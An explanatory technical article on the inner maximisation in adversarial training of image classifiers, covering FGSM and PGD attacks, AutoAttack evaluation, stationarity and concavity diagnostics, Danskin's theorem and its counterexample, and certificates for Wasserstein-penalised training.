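# Testing whether the inner maximisation in adversarial training is well behaved

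## What is the inner maximisation, and what would make it well behaved?

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model, usually an image classifier, to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make it fail. A typical one is an ordinary photograph plus a pattern too faint for a person to notice, on which an otherwise accurate neural network confidently gives the wrong answer. The lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) show a picture of a pig that a network labels an airliner after such a change. Random noise of the same size rarely has this effect, so an attacker has to search for the pattern. In adversarial training, an algorithm does this search at every training step, looking for the most damaging small change to each image, and the model learns from the changed image.

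The search is an optimisation problem that nobody solves exactly for networks of realistic size. Researchers have therefore devised ways to measure how difficult the problem is and how good an approximate solution is.

### The objective and the threat set

The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

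$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, x is an input (for an image, a list of pixel values) and y is its correct label. The symbol 𝔼 means an average over pairs (x, y) drawn from the data distribution 𝒟, or in practice over the training set. L is the loss, usually cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The adversary adds the perturbation δ to the input, and the threat set 𝒮 contains all the perturbations the adversary may use.

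The part in brackets is the inner maximisation, which varies δ while the model stays fixed. The outer minimisation then adjusts θ to reduce the resulting loss. Mądry and colleagues point out that if the value inside the brackets is small, the loss is small for *every* allowed perturbation, so no attack within 𝒮 can succeed. This guarantee holds only if that value is the true maximum, which an algorithm may not find.

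The most common threat set is a box centred on the original image, within which each pixel can change by at most ε. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual ε is 8/255, or eight steps on the 255-step brightness scale. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, it is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Other threat sets limit the Euclidean length of δ, or allow small rotations and shifts. The altered image must also remain a valid image, so Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, explicitly require every pixel to stay between 0 and 1. They also looked for a rigorous justification of the usual values of ε and found none. An obvious upper limit is 0.5, because an adversary who can change every pixel by more than that can turn any image into a uniform grey.

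A box that is narrow in each direction can still contain inputs that change a model's output a lot, because it has so many directions. A CIFAR-10 image, for example, consists of 3,072 numbers. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows this for a linear model, which scores an input by multiplying each of its n numbers by a weight and adding the results. If the weights have average size m, an adversary who moves each number by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by εmn. With the same limit ε on each number, the shift therefore grows in proportion to n.

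### The loss as a landscape

For an image with only two pixels, the allowed perturbations form a square centred on the original image. If the loss at each point is the height of the ground there, the inner maximisation is the search for the highest point in the square.

The input gradient consists of the first derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. It points in the direction in which the loss increases fastest, and its length gives the steepness. The input Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the input moves. For a CIFAR-10 image, it has more than nine million entries. Its eigenvectors are a set of perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector. The curvature is negative where the loss bends down, as on a dome, and positive where it bends up, as in a bowl, while a saddle has directions of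 both kinds.

A local maximum is an allowed perturbation from which no small allowed change increases the loss. It may lie inside the allowed set or on its boundary, where the loss may still be rising in the outward direction. A global maximum has the highest loss in the whole set. If the Hessian of the loss with respect to the perturbation has no positive eigenvalue anywhere in the set, the loss is concave there, and every local maximum is also global. If every eigenvalue is below some fixed negative number, the loss is strongly concave. It then has exactly one maximum, and gradient ascent with suitable step sizes finds it.

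### How attacks climb

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues treats the ground as a flat slope. It computes the gradient once, at the original image, and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign:

$$\delta_{\text{FGSM}} = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

If the slope of the loss is constant across the box, the loss is highest at this corner. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which here increases the loss despite its name, takes shorter steps of size α. After each step it recomputes the gradient and clips any pixel that has left the box back to the boundary. It often starts from a random point in the box.

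A small made-up case shows the difference. Let ε be 0.03, let the adversary change two pixels by amounts a and b, and suppose the loss rises by

$$2a - 10a^2 - 0.5b - 25b^2.$$

At the original image the gradient is (2, −0.5), so FGSM goes to (0.03, −0.03). PGD with α = 0.02 first goes to (0.02, −0.02), where the gradient is (1.6, 0.5). The second component is now positive, so the next step reverses the change to the second pixel and leads to (0.04, 0), which clipping reduces to (0.03, 0).

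| Attack | Perturbation (a, b) | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | (0.03, −0.03) | 0.0435 |
| PGD, first step | (0.02, −0.02) | 0.0360 |
| PGD, second step | (0.03, 0) | 0.0510 |
| PGD, third step | (0.03, −0.02) | 0.0510 |
| PGD, next step with α halved | (0.03, −0.01) | 0.0535 |

The last row is the true maximum. With α fixed at 0.02, PGD would alternate between (0.03, 0) and (0.03, −0.02) forever, so more steps would not help.

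Extra steps also matter on real networks. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against PGD with seven steps. It correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images, 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. The network and the threat set were the same for all three attacks, so accuracy differed only because some attacks searched better than others.

Results that depend this much on the attacker's settings are hard to compare, so Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It runs four attacks with settings fixed in advance. Two are versions of PGD that start with a step of 2ε and, when progress stalls, halve it and return to the best point so far. One maximises the cross-entropy loss, and the other maximises a loss that does not depend on the scale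 of the model's outputs. The third attack looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the attacks individually left accuracies between 44.28% and 53.10%, and together they left 44.04%. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models and found lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, with a drop of more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. AutoAttack is still the usual test. For example, *VanillaBench* (2026) takes its robust models from RobustBench, a leaderboard built on AutoAttack. RobustBench lists 98 models for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 alone.

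### Four meanings of "well behaved"

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) advises anyone evaluating a defence to ask, "Is the true objective well-behaved?" Here "well-behaved" means roughly that gradient search can make progress on the objective. Other authors have used the term in more specific senses, at least four of which are worth distinguishing.

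One is concavity. If the loss is strongly concave over the threat set, the adversary's problem is easy in the textbook sense. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, assume exactly this in their proof that adversarial training converges. Mądry and colleagues, on the other hand, describe the same problem as highly non-concave. (Concavity is easier to secure in the penalised problem, where the adversary pays a price for distance instead of facing a fence.)

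Another is stationarity, which concerns the point where an attack stopped and not the landscape as a whole. Wang and colleagues measure it with a number they call FOSC, for first-order stationary condition. It is the largest gain that the local gradient still promises for a move to anywhere in the threat set:

$$c(x^k)=\max_{x'\in\mathcal{X}}\ \langle x'-x^k,\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x^k,y)\rangle$$

Here x^k is the attack's current point and 𝒳 is the set of all allowed altered images. FOSC is zero where the gradient is zero, and also at a corner of the box if every component of the gradient points towards that corner. In the two-pixel case above, it is 0.015 at (0.03, 0), where PGD got stuck, and zero at the true maximum.

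A landscape might also have many local maxima of nearly the same height, in which case it would hardly matter which one an attack reached. Mądry and colleagues found the inner problem tractable in this sense. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly.

The remaining meaning of "well behaved" is that the loss is nearly linear across the threat set. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, test this by predicting the loss linearly from its value and gradient at the original image. Their measure, γ, is the largest error of that prediction anywhere in the threat set. FGSM picks the corner of the box where the prediction is highest. The prediction is off by at most γ both there and at the true maximum, so FGSM's loss is at most 2γ below the maximum, and one step is enough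 when γ is small.

None of these guarantees the others. Goodfellow and colleagues note that FGSM is exact for logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, meaning that no other perturbation in the box increases the loss more. Yet the logistic loss is convex in the input, the opposite of concave. The maximisation is easy because the loss always rises with a linear score, so the best direction for each pixel is the same everywhere. A perfectly linear loss is also easy to maximise, and it is concave, but all the eigenvalues of its Hessian are zero, so it fails any test for strong concavity.

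By contrast, the two-pixel example is strongly concave, with eigenvalues of −20 and −50 everywhere, but FGSM still misses almost a fifth of the available gain.

Stationarity alone does not show that the attack has found the maximum. For example, if a single pixel's perturbation δ is rescaled to range from −1 to 1 and raises the loss by δ² + 0.2δ, PGD started at −0.5 moves left to −1 and stops there, with a rise of 0.8. FOSC is zero at that point, although the rise would be 1.2 at δ = 1. FOSC is also zero at δ = −0.1, where the loss is *lowest*. If the loss is concave in δ, it never rises above its straight-line prediction, so FOSC is an upper limit on how much the attack has missed. The convergence proof of Wang and colleagues needs both a small FOSC and strong concavity.

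Clustered losses can also mislead, especially in high dimension. Give each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image its own copy of the loss just described and add them up. Every corner of the box is then a local maximum. From a uniformly random start, PGD moves each number to its better end with probability 0.55, so the total averages about 3,133 with a standard deviation of 11. The best of 100,000 restarts would reach about 3,180. The true maximum is 3,686, and a single FGSM step from the centre reaches it. The example is contrived, and nothing suggests that trained networks look like it, but it shows that restarts may agree because of averaging over thousands of coordinates, even when much higher maxima exist. Mądry and colleagues wrote that their experiments do not exclude isolated maxima with much larger values, but that such maxima seem hard to find with gradients.

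Wang and colleagues run these meanings together when they remark that for smaller ε the inner problem becomes "more concave and easier to solve". It does become easier, but not necessarily more concave. Shrinking the box does not change the Hessian at any point that remains inside it, so if the loss curves upwards in some direction at the original image, it does so in a box of any size. A smaller box does reliably make the loss over it closer to linear, because the slope's contribution to the loss shrinks in proportion to ε and the curvature's in proportion to ε².

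Researchers disagree about how linear an ordinary network's loss is at the usual ε. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to networks being too linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) studied networks whose output is made of many linear pieces joined together, and found more changes of piece along the FGSM direction than along random ones. The paper presents this as a refutation of the linear account. The result is a problem for the strict version of that account, in which an image and its adversarial counterpart share one linear piece. It is weaker evidence against near-linearity in Qin and colleagues' sense, because a path can cross many pieces whose slopes barely differ.

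### Every attack gives a lower bound

Whatever the landscape looks like, one fact about attacks always holds. Any perturbation $\hat\delta$ that an attack returns is a member of the threat set, so

$$L(\theta,x+\hat\delta,y)\ \le\ \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y).$$

The loss an attack finds can equal the maximum or fall below it, but can't exceed it. The same is true of averages over a data set, so a measured adversarial loss is never too high, and a measured robust accuracy (the share of inputs still classified correctly after the attack) is never too low. Uesato and colleagues contrast this with ordinary testing, where the average loss on held-out data is an unbiased estimate. Here, any error makes the model look more robust than it is. They call the difference between the true adversarial loss and the measured one the model's obscurity to that attack.

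The difference can be very large. Uesato and colleagues examined a defence that cleans each image with a second network before classifying it. It kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, against perturbations computed for the undefended classifier. When they ran PGD on the cleaning network and the classifier together, accuracy fell to 0%. Taking the worst result for each image over several attacks, as AutoAttack does, tightens the bound, but it is still a lower bound on the error. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018), which describes software for combining attacks in this way, concludes that such results can show that a defence is broken but not that it works.

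Computing the true maximum exactly is NP-hard in general, so an evaluator normally knows the loss the attack reached but not how much higher it could have gone. Diagnostics try to provide indirect evidence about that gap, and would be unnecessary if the true maximum were known. Small curvature would mean that the gradient at the original image is a good guide to the loss in the rest of the box, and a large FOSC would mean that the attack stopped at a point where the loss could still be increased.

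Attacks usually stop when they run out of steps, without making such checks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists automatic convergence checks among AutoAttack's merits, but the checks in AutoAttack's PGD versions determine when to halve the step size, and the run still ends after a fixed 100 iterations. Liang and colleagues ran two of AutoAttack's component attacks well past their default limits, on 88 CIFAR-10 images and 85 from a subset of ImageNet, and found that the defaults mostly stop the search too early. The effect on measured robust accuracy may be modest. On one robust CIFAR-10 model, adding the perturbations from Liang and colleagues' own solver to those from AutoAttack's version of PGD lowered robust accuracy only from 67.33% to 67.26%.

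Some evaluators now run diagnostics routinely. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu, 2021) proposed six automatic indicators that an attack's optimisation has gone wrong, each with a suggested fix. The robustness-testing tool *Auto-ART* (2026) runs checks before its main tests, including a FOSC threshold of 0.1, partly to catch gradient masking. A model with gradient masking resists gradient-based attacks only because its gradients are uninformative.

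## What does training need from the adversary's solution?

An evaluator wants the loss that an attack reaches to be close to the true maximum. Training uses the attack differently. At each step, the algorithm computes the gradient of the loss at the altered image with respect to the parameters θ, and moves θ a short way against it. The move is useful if it lowers the worst-case loss,

$$\varphi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y).$$

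It isn't obvious that it will. The most damaging perturbation changes when θ changes, yet the update treats it as fixed.

### Danskin's theorem

The usual justification is a theorem that Danskin published in 1966. Suppose that the threat set is closed and bounded, as a box is, and that the parameter gradient of the loss exists and varies continuously with θ and δ. Then the worst-case loss has a slope in every direction h:

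$$\varphi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S^*(\theta)} h\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta,y).$$

Here 𝒮*(θ) is the set of *all* perturbations that attain the maximum. If there is only one, φ is differentiable, and its gradient is the gradient of the loss at that perturbation. Roughly, this is because no small allowed change to δ at a maximum increases the loss to first order, so the update can ignore how δ changes with θ.

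Mądry and colleagues drew the stronger corollary that the gradient at *any* maximiser, if it isn't zero, gives a descent direction, meaning that a small enough step against it lowers the worst-case loss. Real networks violate the assumptions, partly because common components such as ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged) have kinks where no derivative exists. These points have measure zero, so Mądry and colleagues expected training never to hit one.

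The other problem is that PGD finds local maxima. Mądry and colleagues responded by considering a smaller threat set, within which the local maximum is the global one, and applying the corollary there. The update then lowers the loss at the adversarial example that PGD found. But the smaller set depends on where PGD stopped, and the loss may rise elsewhere in the box at the same time. They also had experimental support, since the adversarial loss on the training images fell steadily on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

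### Tied maximisers

The corollary is false, as Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, showed with a counterexample. The error in the proof is easy to miss. The proof sets h equal to the gradient at one maximiser, shows that φ rises in the direction h, and concludes that it falls in the direction −h. This inference works for a differentiable function, but a maximum of several functions can have a kink. For instance, |θ| rises in both directions from zero. Danskin's formula gives

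$$\varphi'(\theta;-h)=-\min_{\delta\in\mathcal S^*(\theta)}h\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta,y),$$

which is negative only if h has a positive inner product with the gradient at every tied maximiser.

*Mathematics of Data* (Cevher, 2023), a lecture course by one of the paper's authors, uses the absolute value |θ| as the counterexample. It is the maximum of θδ over δ between −1 and 1. At θ = 0 every δ is a maximiser, and choosing δ = 1 gives an update that raises |θ|. One could object that θ = 0 already minimises |θ|, so no update could have helped.

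An example with two parameters avoids this objection. The adversary has only two perturbations, with losses a·θ and b·θ, where a = (1, 0) and b = (−2, 1). The worst-case loss is the larger of these two losses, which are equal at θ = 0.

| Step from θ = 0, for any t > 0 | Change in a·θ | Change in b·θ | Change in worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −t·a | −t | +2t | +2t |
| −t·b | +2t | −5t | +2t |
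| −t times the average of a and b | +0.5t | −1.5t | +0.5t |
| −t·(0.1, 0.3) | −0.1t | −0.1t | −0.1t |

Both perturbations solve the inner maximisation exactly, yet training on either one raises the worst-case loss, however small the learning rate. Averaging the two gradients doesn't help either. The gradients a and b point more than 90 degrees apart (their inner product is −2), so a step that lowers one loss raises the other. If their inner product were positive, a small step against either gradient would lower both losses.

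Exact ties with conflicting gradients are rare. Under the theorem's assumptions, φ is differentiable at almost every θ, and the corollary's conclusion holds at those points. But training takes steps of finite size. If a·θ exceeds b·θ by a small gap g, the step −t·a raises the worst-case loss when t exceeds g/2. Near-ties can therefore cause the same problem as exact ties when the steps are large compared with the gaps.

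Near-ties also seem to be common. Using restarts, Mądry and colleagues found tightly clustered losses, which is good news for an evaluator, but the maxima were far apart. In the talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher uses a similar plot to argue that the maximiser is typically not unique, which is the case where the corollary is wrong. Neither plot shows whether the ties do harm. That depends on the angles between the *parameter* gradients at the different maxima, since two very different perturbations can lead to much the same change to the model.

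### Combining several maximisers

Latorre and colleagues proposed a remedy called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). As Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, the algorithm runs PGD from several starting points and computes the parameter gradient at each result. It then looks for the shortest weighted average of these gradients, using non-negative weights that sum to one. Finally, it scales this average to length one and steps in the opposite direction.

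In the example above, the shortest average is 0.7a + 0.3b = (0.1, 0.3), the direction in the table's last row. Only a weight on a between 2/3 and 5/7 gives a direction that lowers both losses. If any direction lowers all the tied losses, a small step against the shortest average d does too, because d's inner product with each gradient is at least ‖d‖². If d is zero, no direction lowers them all, as with |θ| at zero.

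In experiments on CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that DDi was more stable than PGD training and increased robustness faster early on for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (a standard layer that rescales a network's internal signals using statistics of the current batch). Ordinary PGD training still did better for networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, which are the usual choice. They wrote that current theory can't explain this. Cevher concedes in his lecture that the lack of descent doesn't seem to matter in practice.

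The small example suggests one possible reason. Suppose training starts at θ = 0 and always uses whichever perturbation is currently worse, beginning with a. In units of the step size t, the worst-case loss over ten steps is 0, 2, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. Several steps raise the loss, but seven of the ten are along −a and three along −b, which add up to ten steps along −(0.1, 0.3). By alternating, ordinary training arrives at DDi's weights without computing them. Subgradient methods generally behave this way on convex functions, where single steps may raise the function although the run as a whole makes progress. A network's loss isn't convex in its parameters, so this explanation remains a guess for real networks.

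An apparent gain from DDi can also come from something other than a better descent direction. Raina and colleagues, including Cevher, applied DDi to language models. A classifier of film reviews kept 61.07% accuracy under a word-substitution attack after DDi training, compared with 20.42% after standard training. The step that scales the gradient to length one had made the model extremely overconfident, which left the attack with hardly any signal to follow. When the attacker rescaled the model's outputs to undo this, accuracy fell to 23.08%. Adding the same scaling to standard training, without adversarial examples, raised apparent robustness to 53.03%. These findings don't show that the image results have the same cause, but they are a reason to test DDi with and without the scaling.

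### When the attack falls short

Even without a tie, an attack that misses the maximum can lead to an update that raises the worst-case loss. In the two-parameter example at θ = (1, 0), the losses are 1 for a and −2 for b. If the attack gets stuck and returns the perturbation for b, the update −t·b raises the worst-case loss by 2t. Liang and colleagues warn that substantially suboptimal inner solutions can make the parameter update misleading, and note that practitioners generally stop the inner search early.

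Two convergence results put a price on such errors. The older one comes from Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, and concerns the penalised problem, with γ as the price per unit of a squared-distance cost. Suppose that at every training step the attack comes within η of the maximum. After T steps,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E\,\|\nabla F(\theta^t)\|^2\ \le\ \frac{2L_{\theta z}^2}{\gamma-L_{zz}}\,\eta\;+\;\sigma\sqrt{\frac{8L_\varphi\Delta_F}{T}}.$$

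F is the average worst-case penalised loss, so the left-hand side measures how far training is from a point where this loss is flat. The last term shrinks as training goes on. It depends on the sampling noise σ, the smoothness L_φ of the worst-case loss and a bound Δ_F on how far F starts above its lowest value. If the error in the attack is fixed, the term with η does not shrink, and the guarantee keeps a fixed error however long training runs.

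The constant in front of η follows from two bounds. L_zz limits how fast the input gradient changes as the input moves. If γ is larger than L_zz, the penalised problem is strongly concave, and a point whose value is within η of the maximum is at most √(2η/(γ − L_zz)) from the maximiser. L_θz limits how fast the *parameter* gradient changes as the input moves, so multiplying it by this distance bounds the error in the update. Squaring that bound gives the first term.

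Without strong concavity, a perturbation with almost the maximal loss need not be close to the maximiser. It can lie on the other side of the box and give a quite different parameter gradient. Sinha and colleagues rule this out by assuming a large enough γ and a loss that is smooth in both inputs and parameters, which excludes ReLU networks. Under these assumptions the maximiser is unique and moves only gradually as θ changes, so ties are no longer a problem either.

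Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, consider penalties too weak to make the adversary's problem concave, which they regard as the realistic case. Their adversarial error η_t is the gap between the true worst-case penalised loss at step t and the one the attack reached, averaged over the training examples. After H steps of projected gradient descent with a suitable constant step size, the average θ̄ of the parameters visited satisfies

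$$F(\bar\theta)-F(\theta^*)\ \le\ \frac{L_\theta\|\theta_0-\theta^*\|}{\sqrt H}+\frac1H\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\eta_t,$$

where θ₀ is the starting point, θ* the best possible parameters and L_θ a bound on the length of the parameter gradient. The attack's average shortfall thus adds directly to the bound on the final loss. An occasional bad attack does little damage, and ties do none, since an exact attack makes every η_t zero whichever maximiser it returns. What the result requires instead is that the loss be convex in θ. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues expect the conclusion to hold near local minima of non-convex losses as well, but they don't prove it.

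In practice η_t is unknown, although the same paper gives a lower bound on it, based on a quantity called the Monge gap. η_t can also change during training, because training changes the model and can move it towards parameters for which the attack works badly. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples and got 95.1% accuracy against FGSM, higher than its 90.3% on unaltered images. Its accuracy against seven steps of PGD was 0.0%, and the measured training loss was low because η_t had become very large.

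If the loss is cross-entropy, even the exact maximum may not be quite what training needs. Cevher's lecture gives an example with four classes in which the correct answer is "dog". One perturbation gives probabilities of 0.49 for dog and 0.51 for cat, so the model is wrong. Another gives 0.26 for dog and at most 0.25 for each other class, so the model is still right. The second has the higher cross-entropy, because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class. Cevher's group therefore trained on perturbations that maximise the lead of a wrong class over the correct one. With ten attack steps, the best model from this training and the best from PGD training were almost equally robust to a version of AutoAttack's PGD (44.32% and 44.36%). By the end of training, however, accuracy against ten-step PGD had fallen from 46.74% to 39.90% for the PGD-trained network, but only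 from 45.67% to 45.39% for the other.

### Jumps between nearby models

If two distant maxima have nearly the same height, a tiny change to the parameters can swap their order. The worst perturbation then jumps from one to the other, and the training gradient jumps with it. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, studied this effect before Latorre and colleagues corrected the corollary. Under smoothness assumptions similar to those of Sinha and colleagues, but without concavity, they proved that the gradients of the worst-case loss at two parameter values θ₁ and θ₂ differ by at most

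$$L_{\theta\theta}\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}.$$

The last part stays the same size however close θ₁ and θ₂ are, because a maximiser can jump across the whole threat set, a distance of up to 2ε.

Their example has a single input x = 1, a single parameter θ and the loss log(1 + exp(θx)). The adversary raises x by ε when θ is positive and lowers it by ε when θ is negative. With ε = 0.6, the slope of the worst-case loss jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 as θ rises through zero. With ε = 1.2, it jumps from −0.1 to 1.1, so the minimum is at θ = 0 and the best robust model ignores its input. Liu and colleagues proved that the same happens to linear classifiers in general when ε is large enough.

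They also looked for jumps in trained CIFAR-10 networks. They moved a network's parameters a small distance in two opposite directions, ran PGD on both resulting models, and measured the cosine similarity between the two perturbations of each image (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). When they chose the direction at random, the perturbations were very similar and robust accuracy hardly changed. When they chose the direction in which the training loss curves most, the similarity was much lower and robust accuracy fell sharply.

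This fits their account but doesn't establish that jumps cause the curvature. A move in that direction changes the model's behaviour a great deal, which could alter the perturbations without any jump. PGD might also have switched between local maxima while the true maximiser stayed the same. The high similarity for random directions is a little surprising, given that PGD starts from random points and Mądry and colleagues found maxima almost at right angles. Shared starting points or differences between the networks might explain it, but it leaves some doubt about how common distant near-ties are.

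Curvature here refers to the *parameter* Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the adversarial loss with respect to θ. Liu and colleagues estimated its 20 largest eigenvalues and found that they grew with ε, even after correcting for the overall scale of the loss. Curvature in the parameters can differ from curvature in the input, which the input Hessian measures. In the one-parameter illustration without an adversary, at θ = 0 and x = 1, the curvature is zero in the input and 0.25 in the parameter.

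Liu and colleagues found that gradients near the end of training were close to zero in ordinary training but increased with ε in adversarial training, as if the parameters were still bouncing around. Their theory allows this but doesn't require it, because it only sets an upper limit on how often large gradients occur. *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* also reports larger and more variable gradients in adversarial training than in ordinary training.

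As a remedy, Liu and colleagues started training with a small ε and increased it gradually. This lowered a CIFAR-10 network's error rate under a version of AutoAttack's PGD from 57.26% to 55.69%. Periodically resetting the learning rate and combining three models saved during training lowered it much more, to 50.29% with a constant ε and 49.73% with an increasing one.

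## When is the adversary's problem provably concave, and how is that checked?

The convergence bound of Sinha and colleagues requires the adversary's problem to be strongly concave. An ordinary network's loss usually isn't strongly concave over a fixed threat set, so they use the penalised problem, in which the adversary maximises the loss minus a penalty that grows with distance from the original input.

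### From a shared budget to a price

The penalty comes from a worst case over whole data distributions. Suppose the adversary may replace the data distribution P₀ with any distribution P whose Wasserstein distance W(P, P₀) is at most ρ. Here W(P, P₀) is the smallest average squared Euclidean distance ‖x − x₀‖² over all ways of turning P₀ into P by moving each image x₀ to a new position x.

Since ρ limits the *average* transport cost, the adversary can leave most images unchanged and move a few a long way. In ordinary adversarial training, each image has its own limit. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, shows that the ordinary worst case is essentially the limiting case of the Wasserstein one, in which ρ bounds the largest single move instead of the average. Chu also notes that the Wasserstein worst case is intractable to compute in general.

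Sinha and colleagues therefore use its dual. Write ℓ(x) for the loss at input x, with the model and the label fixed. Then

$$\sup_{P:\,W(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb E_P[\ell(x)]=\inf_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb E_{P_0}[\varphi_\gamma(x_0)]\Big\},\qquad \varphi_\gamma(x_0)=\max_x\big\{\ell(x)-\gamma\|x-x_0\|^2\big\}.$$

The maximisation on the right is the penalised problem, with γ as the price. (The local linearity measure, also written γ, is unrelated.)

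The upper bound in this equation is easy to prove. By the definition of φ_γ, the loss at any x is at most φ_γ(x₀) + γ‖x − x₀‖². The adversary's moves have an average squared distance of at most ρ, so averaging over them shows that the worst-case loss is at most γρ plus the average of φ_γ. This bound holds for every γ ≥ 0, and by the duality theorem it is exact at the γ that minimises it.

This upper bound is the certificate of Sinha and colleagues. For a given γ, it is exact when ρ equals the average squared distance that the worst-case images move, and it may be loose for other values of ρ. It applies directly to any fixed set of test images. Extending it to the population the data came from adds a statistical error term, which they say may be too large for security-critical use and leave out of their plots.

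In either form, the certificate is valid only if φ_γ is the true maximum. If gradient ascent stops at a lower local maximum, the computed value may fall below the loss it is supposed to bound. Strong concavity prevents this if ascent runs long enough.

### Why a high price makes the problem concave

Let L_zz again limit how fast the input gradient changes as the input moves. The loss can then rise above its tangent at x by at most

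$$\ell(x')-\ell(x)-\nabla\ell(x)\cdot(x'-x)\ \le\ \tfrac{L_{zz}}{2}\|x'-x\|^2.$$

The loss rises at most (L_zz/2)‖x′ − x‖² above its tangent, and the subtracted quadratic penalty falls exactly γ‖x′ − x‖² below its own. The penalised objective therefore lies at least (γ − L_zz/2)‖x′ − x‖² below its tangent, so it is strongly concave with constant 2γ − L_zz if γ is larger than L_zz/2.

The penalty changes the input Hessian H to H − 2γI, which lowers every eigenvalue by 2γ. The penalised objective therefore curves down in every direction at any point where the largest eigenvalue of H is below 2γ.

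Sinha and colleagues state the condition for concavity as γ > L_zz because their theorem covers any penalty that curves at least as much as ½‖x − x₀‖². Their experiments use ‖x − x₀‖², which curves twice as much, so γ > L_zz/2 is enough, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues write the condition this way. Even this can be stricter than necessary, because L_zz bounds both upward and downward curvature, and only upward curvature can prevent concavity.

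How quickly an algorithm can exploit strong concavity depends on the condition number κ, the objective's smoothness constant divided by its strong-concavity constant. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Full-Hessian Oracle Complexity for Nonconvex–Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization*, studied how many queries are needed to bring the gradient of the worst-case loss below a given size. The minimum number grows as √κ when queries return only gradients, and they proved that it still grows with κ when each query also returns the exact Hessian. As γ falls towards L_zz/2, κ can become arbitrarily large, so a barely concave problem can take a long time to solve.

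### The check on trained networks

The true L_zz of a trained network is generally unknown. Sinha and colleagues suggest an approximate check, computing the input Hessian at each training point to see whether the penalty outweighs it. The comparison with formal guarantees covers proved bounds on L_zz.

The first experiment used points in a plane, drawn from a normal distribution and labelled by whether they lay more than √2 from the origin. Points near that border were removed. The network had two small hidden layers of exponential linear units (ELUs), which bend smoothly where a ReLU has a kink. The second experiment used MNIST and a convolutional network, also with ELUs. In this experiment, γ was a multiple of 9.21, the average Euclidean length of a training image.

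| Training data | γ | Largest eigenvalue must be below | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a plane | 2 | 4 | Strongly concave over the training data |
| MNIST | 0.04 × 9.21 ≈ 0.37 | 0.74 | Strongly concave for 98% of the training data |
| MNIST, stronger adversary | 0.02 × 9.21 ≈ 0.18 | 0.37 | Not strongly concave for over 10% of the data |

The two MNIST rows describe separately trained networks, so each threshold applies to a different set of eigenvalues. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that at the lower penalty their method loses its guarantee and becomes a heuristic like the others.

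They also trained a ReLU version of the small network. Its decision boundary was lopsided, while the ELU network's was symmetrical around the origin, and they attribute the difference to the missing guarantee. The picture is weak evidence for that, because a ReLU network this small can only have a boundary made of a few straight pieces, however well the attack works.

### What the check leaves open

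MNIST has 60,000 training images, so a 2% failure rate is about 1,200 images. These can matter disproportionately because the Wasserstein adversary has one budget for the whole data set and uses it where the loss rises most per unit of budget, and strong upward curvature increases the gain from long moves. If ascent underestimated φ_γ by 5 on each of these images and was exact on the rest, the certificate would be too low by 0.1, a large error for a network with at least 99% test accuracy.

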